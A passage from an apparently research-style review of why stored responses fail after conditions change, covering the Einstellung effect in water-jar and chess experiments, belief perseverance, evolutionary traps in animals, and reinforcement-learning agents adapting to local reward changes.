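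*Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports Luchins's figures. After five practice problems, over 80% of people missed the short method on problems like the second one, and 64% failed to solve the problem that required it, compared with only 5% of a control group that skipped the practice.

This water jar experiment comes close to measuring brittleness alone. The three jar sizes and the target are all anyone needs to solve the problem, so the people who failed didn't lack information, and practice lowered the success rate from 95% to 36%. The stored method wasn't out of date, since it still solves the problems people learned it on. They failed because they mistook the new problem for one the method would solve.

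It's harder to call the long method a mistake on the second problem, because it gives the right answer and looking for a better method takes time. But on the third problem, a solver who tries it gets 42 instead of 25 and immediately knows it has failed. In the cost models, an agent that works out a new answer gets a good one, but many of Luchins's participants had every reason to look for a new method and still couldn't find a one-step subtraction. A stored response can apparently make it harder to think of a new one.

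Later experiments suggest how this happens. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes studies in which people thought aloud while looking for another method and kept starting with the wrong jar. In eye-tracking studies, people who never found the alternative kept attending to the parts of the standard solution.

Luchins also claimed that the number of practice problems made no difference beyond the first, but he gave no systematic evidence. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this claim on 81 undergraduates, who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems. The students then tried two problems that could be solved by either the long or the short solution, one that could be solved only by the short solution, and two more that could be solved by either.

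| Practice problems | Solved the short-method-only problem | Used short method on both earlier problems | Used short method on both later problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 89% | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 20 | 75% | 12% | 38% |
| 40 | 43% | 7% | 29% |

Practice clearly mattered, although the groups were so small that minor differences between them mean little. Most students overlooked the short method after just one practice problem, but a sizeable share failed the problem that required it only after 20 or more. Being forced to find the short method also helped students use it later. Among those with ten practice problems, none had used it on both problems before the one that required it, but 60% used it on both problems afterward.

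After five practice problems, all of these students solved the problem that 64% of Luchins's participants failed. The reason is unclear. Luchins tested children as well as adults, while these students all attended one university, so his 64% probably shouldn't be taken as typical of educated adults.

Practice also had a larger effect on the students solving water-jar problems than on people in the human habit experiments, where thousands of key presses for snacks made little difference. One possible reason is that the snack eaters knew exactly what had changed, while nobody told the students that the problems had changed.

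Warnings seem to help somewhat. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). However, according to a later water-jar paper quoted by the software company Psychology Software Tools, most attempts to prevent or weaken the mental set had been ineffective. *Einstellung defused* replaced the mental arithmetic with real jars at a sink, which, judging by its title, defused the effect. Handling the jars plausibly draws attention to moves that the formula leaves out.

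### A familiar checkmate

Luchins's participants had been using their method for a few minutes. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied chess players, who had been storing responses for years and whose skill is measured on a common rating scale. They showed strong players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. The position contained a "smothered mate", a well-known five-move sequence in which the attacker gives up the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces. It also contained a less familiar checkmate in three moves.

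Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. Weaker players saw only this second version. The table gives skill in standard deviations above the average rated player.

| Players | Skill | Found the short win when both were possible | Found it when it was the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
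| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

None of the Candidate Masters found the three-move win while the smothered mate was available, although all of them were capable of finding it. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game. This estimate is rough because each group had only 6 to 11 experts and the comparison at the bottom of the scale is between two success rates of 0%. But a second experiment with four more ordinary positions gave a similar figure. Its success rates were 92% for Grand and International Masters, 69% for Masters and 35% for Candidate Masters.

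The experts who failed all said they had kept looking for a shorter solution after finding the first one, and they looked for about as long as those who succeeded, typically 7 to 10 seconds in both groups. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by the same researchers, reports an eye-tracking study of new groups of Candidate Masters. While these players believed they were searching for an alternative, they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares they needed.

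This supports the account of the water jars. A familiar idea directs players' attention to whatever fits it, so they search for a better idea using a biased sample of the position. The effect continued even when the familiar solution was no longer available. Experts who saw only the version with just the short win found it in 37 seconds. A comparable group who had first seen the version that also allowed the familiar solution took 78 seconds, even though they had already studied an almost identical board.

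The players had little idea this would happen. Twelve other experts saw both solutions and guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. If people underestimate the effect this much, they are unlikely to guard against it.

Players may also be more likely to reject a familiar move when its failure is easy to see. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) included positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved away from it. This resembles the simulated agent that replanned when its target vanished. But in one of Bilalić and colleagues' positions, the familiar move also led to a forced loss, and only 13% of Candidate Masters found the right move. Perhaps that loss was harder to see. If so, a bad result helps players avoid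 the familiar move only if they can foresee it in time.

The third chess experiment involved a stored objection rather than a stored solution. Twelve specialists in one opening saw a position where pushing a certain pawn was the right plan, and then one where a bishop stood on a different square and the push no longer worked. All twelve got both right. In a third position, the bishop was still on the new square, but a knight had also moved, which made the push good again. Most players mentioned the push and rejected it. Four of the five Grand Masters eventually found it, but none of the other seven players did.

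In effect, the players had stored "the push fails" under the bishop's position alone, even though that verdict had also depended on the knight.

### Does expertise make people rigid?

Experts have more stored responses than novices and retrieve them faster, so they might have more trouble when a problem needs something else. But they also know more alternatives and notice finer differences between situations (in this report's terms, their keys are more detailed), so they might instead have less trouble.

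The chess results favour the second prediction. In the second experiment, Grand and International Masters often saw the best move immediately, perhaps because they knew the unusual solutions better and so had nothing to overcome. When they didn't see it immediately, they still went on to find it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters. These counts exclude the position in which nobody saw the best move immediately. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise is the way to avoid inflexibility.

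Natural talent complicates this, since people who are flexible to begin with may be more likely to become Grand Masters. The rules of chess also never change, which matters more for stale responses. A pattern learned twenty years ago still wins wherever it applies, so these experiments test whether players use a pattern where it doesn't fit, rather than whether they keep using one that has become outdated.

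In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play modified versions of the card game bridge against a computer. According to a summary by Bilalić and colleagues, changes to the game's deep structure hurt experts more than novices, while changes to its appearance hurt novices more. The experts still played the modified game better than the novices did.

Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is an expert yet. This is a fair objection to the claim that experts are rigid within their own field, but changing the rules is still the right way to test what happens to stored responses when conditions change.

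This result may overstate how brittle experts are, because an expert has more to lose. If an expert's score falls from 90 to 70 while a novice's falls from 50 to 45, the expert has lost four times as much but is still well ahead. Some of the loss may be the advantage that the old knowledge used to give. To measure brittleness, we would have to compare the expert with someone who has the same knowledge of bridge but works out each play afresh under the new rules, rather than with a novice.

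A study of accountants comes closer to showing that stored knowledge can make experts do worse than novices, rather than only removing their advantage. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes research in which participants read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the law correctly, although they had just read it. Another study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of water in a tilted glass, supposedly because of their experience with drinks, but a more controlled replication found the opposite.

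Dane, in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He proposes that how entrenched people become, meaning how stable their ways of understanding a field are, depends on their surroundings and what they attend to as well as on their expertise. Chess experts face unfamiliar positions in every game, which would explain why they stay fairly flexible. An accountant who has applied the same deductions for years gets less practice at noticing exceptions. This fits the rats that stayed flexible when their routine changed, but Dane's argument is theoretical, and comparing chess players with accountants can't test it properly because their tasks differ in so many other ways.

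### Emergencies that pilots expect

Airline pilots regularly practise responses they may never need. Mandatory checks must use standardized scenarios, so pilots often know roughly what is coming. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), an account of research by Steve Casner of NASA and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams, pilots in several fatal crashes had neglected to apply skills they had learned in training.

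In a 2013 simulator study, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from the standard training programme, including an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift. Each pilot faced each emergency both in the familiar way and unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies were familiar, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots when the same emergencies came as a surprise.

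The pilots had stored a response that was still right, but they didn't reliably retrieve it, so this failure is neither a stale response nor a false match. In training, pilots know from the schedule that a stall is about to happen, so they practise recovering from stalls without practising how to recognize them. The key for retrieving the response has come to include this advance warning, which is absent in a real emergency.

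Not all of the difference counts as brittleness, though. A pilot who expects a stall has information that a surprised pilot lacks, so even a surprised pilot who reasoned perfectly would need a moment to work out what was happening. Surprise can also disrupt thinking in general. The study shows that success in a predictable test is weak evidence of how well pilots will do without warning, but it doesn't separate these causes.

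Varied training appears to help. Dutch researchers later compared pilots who trained on predictable scenarios with pilots who trained on unpredictable and variable ones, and concluded that the unpredictable and variable training transferred better to unexpected situations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how surprised they were or how they performed on control tests. The benefit may therefore have come from recognizing the problem better rather than from staying calmer, although a lack of significant difference is weak evidence for that.

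### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In the water jar and chess experiments, solvers have to notice for themselves that a stored method doesn't fit the problem. In experiments on belief perseverance, experimenters tell participants that the basis for a conclusion was false, and many keep the conclusion anyway.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The experimenters then gave each participant a score fixed in advance, which Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance* lists as 10, 17 or 24 right out of 25. Afterwards, the experimenters explained that the scores were random and unrelated to the participants' answers.

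Participants understood and accepted this explanation. But those who had "succeeded" still rated their ability higher than those who had "failed" did, and expected to do better in future. Observers who had seen and heard everything, including the explanation, also kept their first impressions.

Chance decided who got which score, so the groups should have been about equally perceptive, and a lasting difference in their opinions of themselves is an error. A participant might have based her new opinion partly on memories of real occasions when she had read people well, and those memories would still count as evidence after the score was withdrawn. But the false score must have influenced which memories came to mind.

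The belief may survive because the participant builds on the score before the experimenter withdraws it. She explains the score to herself ("I've always been good with people") and draws further conclusions from that explanation. When the score is withdrawn, she discards it but keeps the explanation and the conclusions, just as invalidating a stored answer can leave the answers derived from it in place.

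Debriefing worked better when the experimenters also described the perseverance process. Ross and colleagues report that this was generally enough to remove participants' false views of themselves. This may be because the description cast doubt on everything a participant had concluded about herself since the test, so she no longer needed to trace each conclusion back to the score.

### Why people don't keep track of their reasons

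In 1986 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that it is often reasonable to hold beliefs without remembering the grounds for them. He rejected the "foundations theory", the view that people should keep track of their original justifications and give up any belief that no longer has one. He argued that people generally can't remember their justifications and shouldn't try, because the records would take up too much of a limited memory. He also thought it absurd to conclude, as the theory implies, that most of our beliefs are unreasonable. He favoured a "coherence theory", the view that people should change their beliefs as little as they can while making them fit together and explain one another as well as possible.

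Harman thought that people should drop a belief if they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good. But they can apply this rule only if they know what their reasons were.

Two drivers each remember that they should leave home at 8:20. One worked this out from the time it takes to cross the old bridge. The other chose 8:20 because her son's school opens at 8:30, and her route doesn't use the bridge. Neither remembers her reason when they hear that the bridge has closed.

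The first driver should reconsider, but the second has no reason to. If their other beliefs are also the same, any rule that uses only current beliefs and the news must produce the same result for both, so it will either leave the first with an outdated answer or make the second redo work unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues' theorem about memory rests on the same reasoning.

Checking for contradictions doesn't solve the problem either. "The bridge is closed" doesn't contradict "leave at 8:20", because both drivers have forgotten the belief that connected them. An agent in this position can keep all its conclusions, discard them all, or work through them again one by one.

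Whether it is worth recording the grounds for conclusions depends on how often those grounds fail. Say someone has 1,000 conclusions, and that noting the grounds for each takes five seconds and reworking one takes a minute. Making the notes takes about 83 minutes. If a new fact undermines ten of the conclusions, the notes reduce the reworking from 1,000 minutes to ten. Assuming that the person would otherwise rework everything, and ignoring the time spent reading the notes, they save time on average if the chance of such a fact turning up is more than about 8%. Someone who would otherwise just keep the old conclusions saves no time, so the notes are worthwhile only if acting on ten wrong answers would be worse than spending 93 minutes making the notes and reworking those ten.

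Harman's argument is therefore strongest when little changes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* likewise links people's reluctance to revise beliefs to finite memory and the mental effort of revision. It also describes attempts to justify this reluctance by arguing that merely having a belief gives some reason to keep it.

Forgetting seems a weak explanation for the suicide-note experiments, though. The participants had received their scores shortly before, and the experimenters told them exactly which evidence to discount. They may have lost the connection between the score and the conclusions they had drawn from it. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) rejects Harman's defence of such beliefs and argues that keeping them is irrational, which is also most people's intuition.

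Both sides can be partly right. It may be sensible for an agent with limited resources not to store the reasons for its beliefs, even though it will end up with wrong beliefs when those reasons no longer hold. The burden of keeping records is also different for a computer, which can store the reasons alongside each conclusion, as programs called truth maintenance systems have done since the 1970s.

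## Field studies of evolved responses in altered habitats

An animal can act on an answer that it never worked out and does not understand. After a sea turtle lays her eggs on a beach, she returns to the water by heading for the moonlight over the ocean. Past turtles that did this reached the sea and left more young, so the response spread by natural selection. A living turtle only has to see a light and move towards it. Robert Krulwich's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (KUNC, 2013) describes how the lights of beach hotels now send some turtles the wrong way.

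The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than compute fitness (success in leaving descendants). The turtle carries out a response that used to bring descendants, even where it no longer does, without comparing how many descendants each direction would bring her. The same goes for a person who overeats sugar because sweetness once marked good food. *Evolution of the polycrisis* notes that researchers usually call these cases "evolutionary mismatch" in humans and "evolutionary traps" in other species.

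Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, defined an evolutionary trap as a break between a cue that an animal uses to make a decision and the outcome that normally went with it. The usual cause is a sudden human change to the environment. The trap is called ecological if the decision is where to live or breed. Later work by Bruce Robertson and others, including a 2013 review, uses a stricter test. The animal has to prefer a poor habitat to a better one that is available (Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues, 2018, *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*), so an animal that lives in a poor habitat only because nothing better is available doesn't count as trapped.

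*An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems*, by Swearer, Morris and colleagues, describes how a trap can form when the habitat changes, the cues change, or both. Animals mistake something new for familiar habitat when it carries an old cue, and their evolved response becomes outdated when the cue stays the same but the conditions it signals get worse.

### Beetles on bottles, mayflies on roads

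In the early 1980s, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found a male jewel beetle in Western Australia clinging to a discarded beer bottle and trying to mate with it. They set out four bottles of the same kind on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and each stayed until the biologists moved him, including one that ants were biting on the genitals.

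Male jewel beetles tried to mate with beer bottles that were golden brown with small bumps near the base. Females are large, golden brown and dimpled. The bottles had long been dry, so the beer didn't attract the males. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that the colour and the reflections from the bumps set off the mating response. That is plausible, but testing it would require bottles with one feature and not the other. Six beetles are also too few to show how often males make this mistake, or whether it reduces the number of young. KUNC reports that brewers removed the bumps for the beetles' sake and that beetle life then returned to normal, but gives no source.

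Mayflies grow up in water and have to lay their eggs there. They find it by looking for horizontally polarized light, which vibrates mostly in the horizontal direction. Smooth, dark, level surfaces reflect light this way, and for most of the Earth's history, such a surface on land was nearly always water. Robertson and colleagues report that natural water polarizes about 30% to 80% of the light it reflects, while asphalt, cars, glass buildings and solar panels often polarize 95% to 100%. Many freshwater insects may use no other cue to find water.

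*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes huge numbers of mayflies laying their eggs on an asphalt bridge over the Danube in the summers of 2012 and 2013. An earlier observer had counted 1.5 million mayflies on a lit road in one night. Mayflies also lay eggs on shiny black cars. According to *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces*, each batch holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, which soon dry out and die.

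Lamps attract mayflies too, so the bridge alone doesn't prove that polarization is the cause. A field experiment in *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* better separates the effects of lamplight and polarization. Smooth black plastic, which polarizes light strongly, drew the most mayflies. A matte black surface with the texture of a rose petal, which polarizes light weakly, drew almost none, so blackness alone can't explain the attraction.

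Robertson and colleagues tested a wider range of surfaces on aquatic flies. They filled trays with salad oil beside five tributaries of the Hudson River. The trays came in five shades, from white to black, which polarized 16%, 28%, 51%, 87% and about 99% of the light they reflected. The middle values resemble natural water and the top two resemble nothing in nature. The trays caught 6,720 flies. In all seven families common enough to analyse, catches tended to rise with polarization, and the flies generally preferred the unnatural surfaces to the ones that resembled water. (Two families did turn up less often at the very top of the scale than just below it.)

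Stronger polarization attracts more insects, even above 80%, the maximum for real water. One possible reason comes from research on a parasitic worm that makes infected mantids jump into water. *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* reports that strong polarization is a reliable sign of water that lasts all year, where the worm won't dry out. Until people built roads, a rule of preferring stronger polarization gave the same results as one that did so only up to 80%, so selection had no way to favour the rule with the limit. Asphalt lies outside the range over which selection tested the stored rule, but insects still follow the rule there.

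The beetles and the mayflies both make false matches, though their responses still work on female beetles and rivers, respectively. Fishers have exploited this kind of error. Swearer and colleagues point out that octopuses shelter in holes, and that people have caught them by lowering pots into the sea since at least the third century.

Lake sturgeon are a closer example of a stale response. They start to spawn in response to water temperature and the phase of the moon, which used to bring their larvae into the river at a good time. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* reports that spawning dates have shifted over the decades as the climate has changed, and links the shift to lower larval survival through experiments on how many larvae survive predators under different conditions. The sturgeon still identify the cues correctly, but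 the cues no longer coincide with good conditions for their young.

A driver who hears about a closed bridge can change her route the same day, but selection can change an inherited response only over generations, and only if some animals already respond differently. People who want a quicker remedy have to change the surroundings. In Krulwich's example, hummingbirds mistook red insulators on electric fences for flowers and died touching them, so the manufacturer stopped using red.

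### The wasp that repeats itself

The most famous example of rigid animal behaviour is the digger wasp *Sphex*. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to look around, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to look again. In the popular version, she never pulls it straight in, even when one experimenter moved it forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems clever but is mechanical, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story in print over a period of 30 years.

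*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote of a wasp that repeats its routine each time its prey is moved to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported forty repeats in 1879. But in the same chapter, Fabre described a second colony of the same species whose wasps stopped repeating the routine after a few attempts. Later observers also got mixed results.

| Observer | What happened when the prey kept moving |
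|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | One wasp was still repeating her visit after 40 trials |
| Fabre, second colony | The first wasp dragged the prey straight in after two or three repeats, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | One wasp stopped repeating after four, four and seven trials on different days |
| Baerends (1941), a related species | Up to 20 repeats, then straight in |
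| Teschner (1959), another related species | Three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann (1985) | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the pattern, and 9 gave up or didn't finish |

A popular biology book of 1931 described Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' contrary result in a single paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer whose 1963 book introduced the story to cognitive science, used that paragraph but left out the Peckhams' result.

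The wasp's visit to the nest before it brings in prey may also be more useful than it looks. Some wasps use it to turn round so that they can pull the prey in backwards. A wasp may find parasites that have got into the nest. Jane Brockmann thought that repeatedly repositioning the prey helps keep it from getting stuck in the tunnel. Wasps of the species Baerends studied look after several nests at once, and after a single inspection they remember for the rest of the day how much food each one needs.

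Keijzer concludes that endless repetition is not standard. That seems right, but repetition was still common in Brockmann's test. Among the 22 wasps that either completed the test or broke the pattern, slightly more than half repeated the visit every time. Because the wasps differ from one another, anyone who picks the most striking one as the example will get the wrong idea of the rest. The same caution applies to the beetle on the bottle, which became famous for similar reasons.

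### When selection favours fixed responses

Selection doesn't always favour animals that learn, even though fixed responses fail like this. In 1991 David Stephens argued, as *On the Evolution of Learning* summarizes it, that learning is favoured when conditions differ from one generation to the next but stay regular within an animal's life. If conditions never change, an inherited response works without the drawbacks of learning. If they change unpredictably from moment to moment, an animal can't learn anything useful from past experience.

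A small invented model shows all of this. Each day an animal eats either red or blue berries. One colour is nutritious and worth 1 unit, and the other is worth nothing. At the start of each generation, a random draw makes red the nutritious colour with probability $q$ and blue otherwise. On every later day, the draw is repeated with probability $w$, at the same odds. Otherwise the nutritious colour stays the same.

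An animal with a fixed taste for red gains $q$ a day on average. A learner eats whichever colour was nutritious yesterday, and pays 0.1 a day for the ability to learn. Ignoring its first day, it gains

$$(1-w) + w\left[q^2 + (1-q)^2\right] - 0.1.$$

| | Colour usually lasts ($w = 0.05$) | New draw every day ($w = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Either colour equally likely ($q = 0.5$) | Fixed 0.50, learner 0.875 | Fixed 0.50, learner 0.40 |
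| Nearly always red ($q = 0.95$) | Fixed 0.95, learner 0.895 | Fixed 0.95, learner 0.805 |

The learner does better in only one of the four worlds, where conditions differ between generations but change little within each animal's lifetime. If blue permanently became the nutritious colour in the bottom-left world, the fixed animal would drop from 0.95 to 0, while a learner would get 0.9. The long stability that made the fixed response slightly better is also why the animal has no other response. Polarized light is a cue of this kind, since it has reliably marked water since before there were roads.

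Aimee Dunlap and Stephens bred fruit flies for dozens of generations, pairing either a colour or a smell with a bad taste. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, the results supported the view that how reliable such associations have been over a species' history shapes what it learns.

The model also assumes that the animal finds out each day whether it chose well. A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road dies without finding out what happened to them, so she could not learn from the mistake however regular conditions were during her life.

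### How common are traps?

Robertson and Hutto warned in 2006 that much of the literature cited as support for ecological traps might be weak. Proving that a trap exists requires measuring both which habitat the animals prefer and how well they survive and reproduce in each. A habitat may be crowded because animals die less often there, not because they prefer it.

Swearer and colleagues found 518 studies of how marine animals respond to rapid changes caused by people. Only 18 both tested preference by experiment and measured survival or reproduction directly. Six of the 18 found evidence consistent with a trap, seven found that the animals chose well, and five found no clear difference between habitats. Researchers tend to look where they suspect a problem, so these counts don't imply that a third of altered habitats are traps. They do show that good choices are at least as easy to find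 as bad ones when researchers check for both.

*What do we know (and need to know)* (2021) combined 646 measurements from 38 papers on 29 animal species and found that urban habitats act more as safe sites than as ecological traps. The results varied a lot, partly because studies measured preference and success differently. They are also biased against finding traps, because a species that a city trapped badly enough may no longer be there to study. For some groups, the evidence is still too thin to judge. Tanalgo, Dela Cruz and Russo (2025), in *Susceptibility of bats to ecological and evolutionary traps*, report that the mechanisms and effects of possible traps for bats remain unclear.

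Even a well-proven trap is not necessarily a case of brittleness, which requires that the animal had enough information to do better. The flies at the oil trays could evidently tell 87% polarization from 51%, since they chose between the surfaces. But a fly that worked out its choice afresh would also need to know that water never polarizes light that strongly, and nothing in its own life or its ancestors' could have taught it that. The beetle may be a clearer case, because half an hour on hard glass provides plenty of evidence that something is wrong, though its nervous system may not be able to register that evidence. In the lever tests, experimenters could check that the rats knew about the change. The field studies include no such check, so they can show that an inherited response fails but not that the animal could have known better.

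## Tests of reinforcement-learning agents after a change in reward or layout

Experimenters can control everything an artificial agent experiences and inspect much of what it stores. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward over time. Model-free agents choose actions using stored values, while model-based agents plan with a learned model.

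### A reward that changes in one place

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the revaluation test for animals to reinforcement-learning agents. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two exits on opposite sides, here called north and south. At first the north exit gives 4 points and the south exit gives 2, so a trained agent heads north from almost everywhere.

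The experimenters then cut the north reward to 1. For a while they start the agent only in a small zone around the north exit, and that exit is the only way out of the zone. The agent experiences the new reward many times but never practises going south. The experimenters then put it midway between the exits and watch which way it goes. An agent that still heads north is brittle in the strict sense, because it has seen everything it needs to work out that south is now better.

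Van Seijen and colleagues next let the agent train everywhere and measured how long it took to switch. Their measure is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of episodes in the $i$-th test in which the agent reaches the south exit in time, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests. If an agent succeeds in none of the episodes in its first test, half in its second and all from then on, with 1,000 steps between tests, its regret is 1,500 steps. An agent that switches immediately has a regret of zero.

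On a 25-by-4 grid, an agent that learned a model and replanned fully at every step had zero regret, even when it learned at a tenth of the usual speed. Two standard model-free methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, had regrets of about 15,000 and 40,000 steps.

But having a model wasn't enough. Regret was about 1,700 steps for agents whose models predicted one step ahead, 25,000 for two steps and 35,000 for five. A two-step prediction from a single action depends on what the agent does on the second step. The agent learned these predictions while it was heading north, so they still describe an agent that heads north. The successor representation has the same weakness.

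Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero, the most impressive model-based program at the time, on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero learns a model of a game and searches through possible moves. Its best regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free agent. MuZero therefore adapted faster but still needed retraining, whereas a good planner would have adapted immediately.

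In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) objected that regret above zero is hard to interpret, because almost any learner will switch once it can train everywhere, and many things besides planning affect how soon it does. They simplified the test by scoring the agent from starting points throughout the environment while it was still training only in the northern zone. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible score both before and after the change.

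Wan and colleagues first compared three simple model-based agents that had learned the original task about equally well. The only one that passed used its model to update the stored values of randomly chosen cells, so the lower reward affected values across the grid. Another agent updated only the value of the cell it was standing on. It failed because it stood only in the northern zone during this phase, so its values elsewhere never changed, even though its model contained the right information. They think this partly explains MuZero's result, since MuZero updates its values only for states it has visited. The third agent used a two-step model and failed for the reason given above.

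Model-free Sarsa kept going north and collected 1 point, while the two failed agents mostly moved back and forth between the exits and earned nothing. A partly updated store can therefore do more harm than one that is consistently out of date.

### Why the models stayed out of date

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a neural-network model from images. PlaNet searches its model's predictions each time it chooses an action, while DreamerV2 uses its model to train a separate policy. Each agent had to move a two-jointed arm to one of two targets with the same rewards as the exits. Both learned the original task but failed after the change.

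The agents failed because most of the samples they trained on after the change still showed the old reward. These samples were drawn at random from a replay buffer, a large record of past experience. Designers use replay buffers because a network that trains only on its latest experience tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the samples from the north target predate the change, and the network learns the average reward. Its prediction is then

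$$4\rho + 1(1-\rho) = 1 + 3\rho,$$

which exceeds the 2 points available in the south whenever $\rho$ is above one third. In a later experiment on the same task, DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 for the north target, as it would if half the samples were old. It therefore still ranked the targets in the wrong order.

Wan and colleagues tried emptying the buffer when the change occurred and refilling it with 50 episodes of random movement. The agents wouldn't normally get this help, since they had no signal that anything had changed. DreamerV2 had mispredicted the north reward when it kept the old data. It now predicted that reward correctly but began to mispredict the rewards everywhere else, because all its new data came from the northern zone.

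Wan and colleagues modified linear Dyna, an older method with a simpler model. It describes each state by a few features, so learning about one state affects the predictions for only a few others. The modified method passed the test, but it failed when they replaced its linear functions with neural networks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from these results that learning a model and planning with it are not enough to make an agent revise its knowledge selectively.

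### Which memories to delete

A year later, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found a fix, described in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. When an ordinary buffer fills up, it deletes its oldest samples, wherever they came from. If their buffer already holds enough samples from places close to the newest one, it deletes the oldest of those. New experience near the north target therefore replaces samples of the old reward there, while samples from other places remain.

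The agent has to know which states are close together. To learn this, it moves at random at the start of training and trains a network to give similar codes to states that are one action apart. With the new buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and the neural version of Dyna all came close to the best possible score after the change. On a version of the hill task, the new buffer needed about 30,000 samples, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed.

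This is a form of invalidation in which new evidence about a place replaces old evidence about it. It works for local changes that the agent experiences directly. It would not help a driver who reads at home that a distant bridge has closed, because the outdated memories are tied to the bridge and the driver learned of the closure elsewhere.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in small environments that were easy to explore. They point out that a change in layout would also alter the distances between states. The buffer's measure of distance is itself a stored result, so it can become outdated. If a wall went up between two neighbouring cells, for example, the buffer would still treat them as neighbours and might delete good memories of one because of new experience in the other.

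Some changes, such as damage to a robot's motors, affect an agent everywhere at once. After such a change, a sample's age seems to predict its usefulness better than its location does. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, on a simulated two-legged walker. They compared training on the full record, on only the latest 10,000 steps, and on a buffer designed to preserve a broad mix of past experience. The table gives the average score after the change, over five runs.

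| Change | Full record | Latest 10,000 steps | Broad mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternating between full and half strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old data helped after large permanent changes. It hurt when the old conditions kept returning, and it hurt most when nothing changed. It also hurt after a smaller permanent change, when the motors dropped to 60% of their strength instead of 50%.

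Yang and colleagues explain this with a small statistical model. Suppose an agent estimates some quantity from $n_o$ old and $n_f$ fresh observations, each with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the true value has shifted by $M$ since the old ones. The best weight to give the old average is

$$\beta^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n_f}{M^2 + \sigma^2/n_o + \sigma^2/n_f}.$$

With 100 old observations, 10 fresh ones and a variance of 1, the old data should get 91% of the weight if the value has not shifted, 50% if it has shifted by 0.3, and 9% if it has shifted by 1. Slightly stale data can be more useful than very little fresh data.

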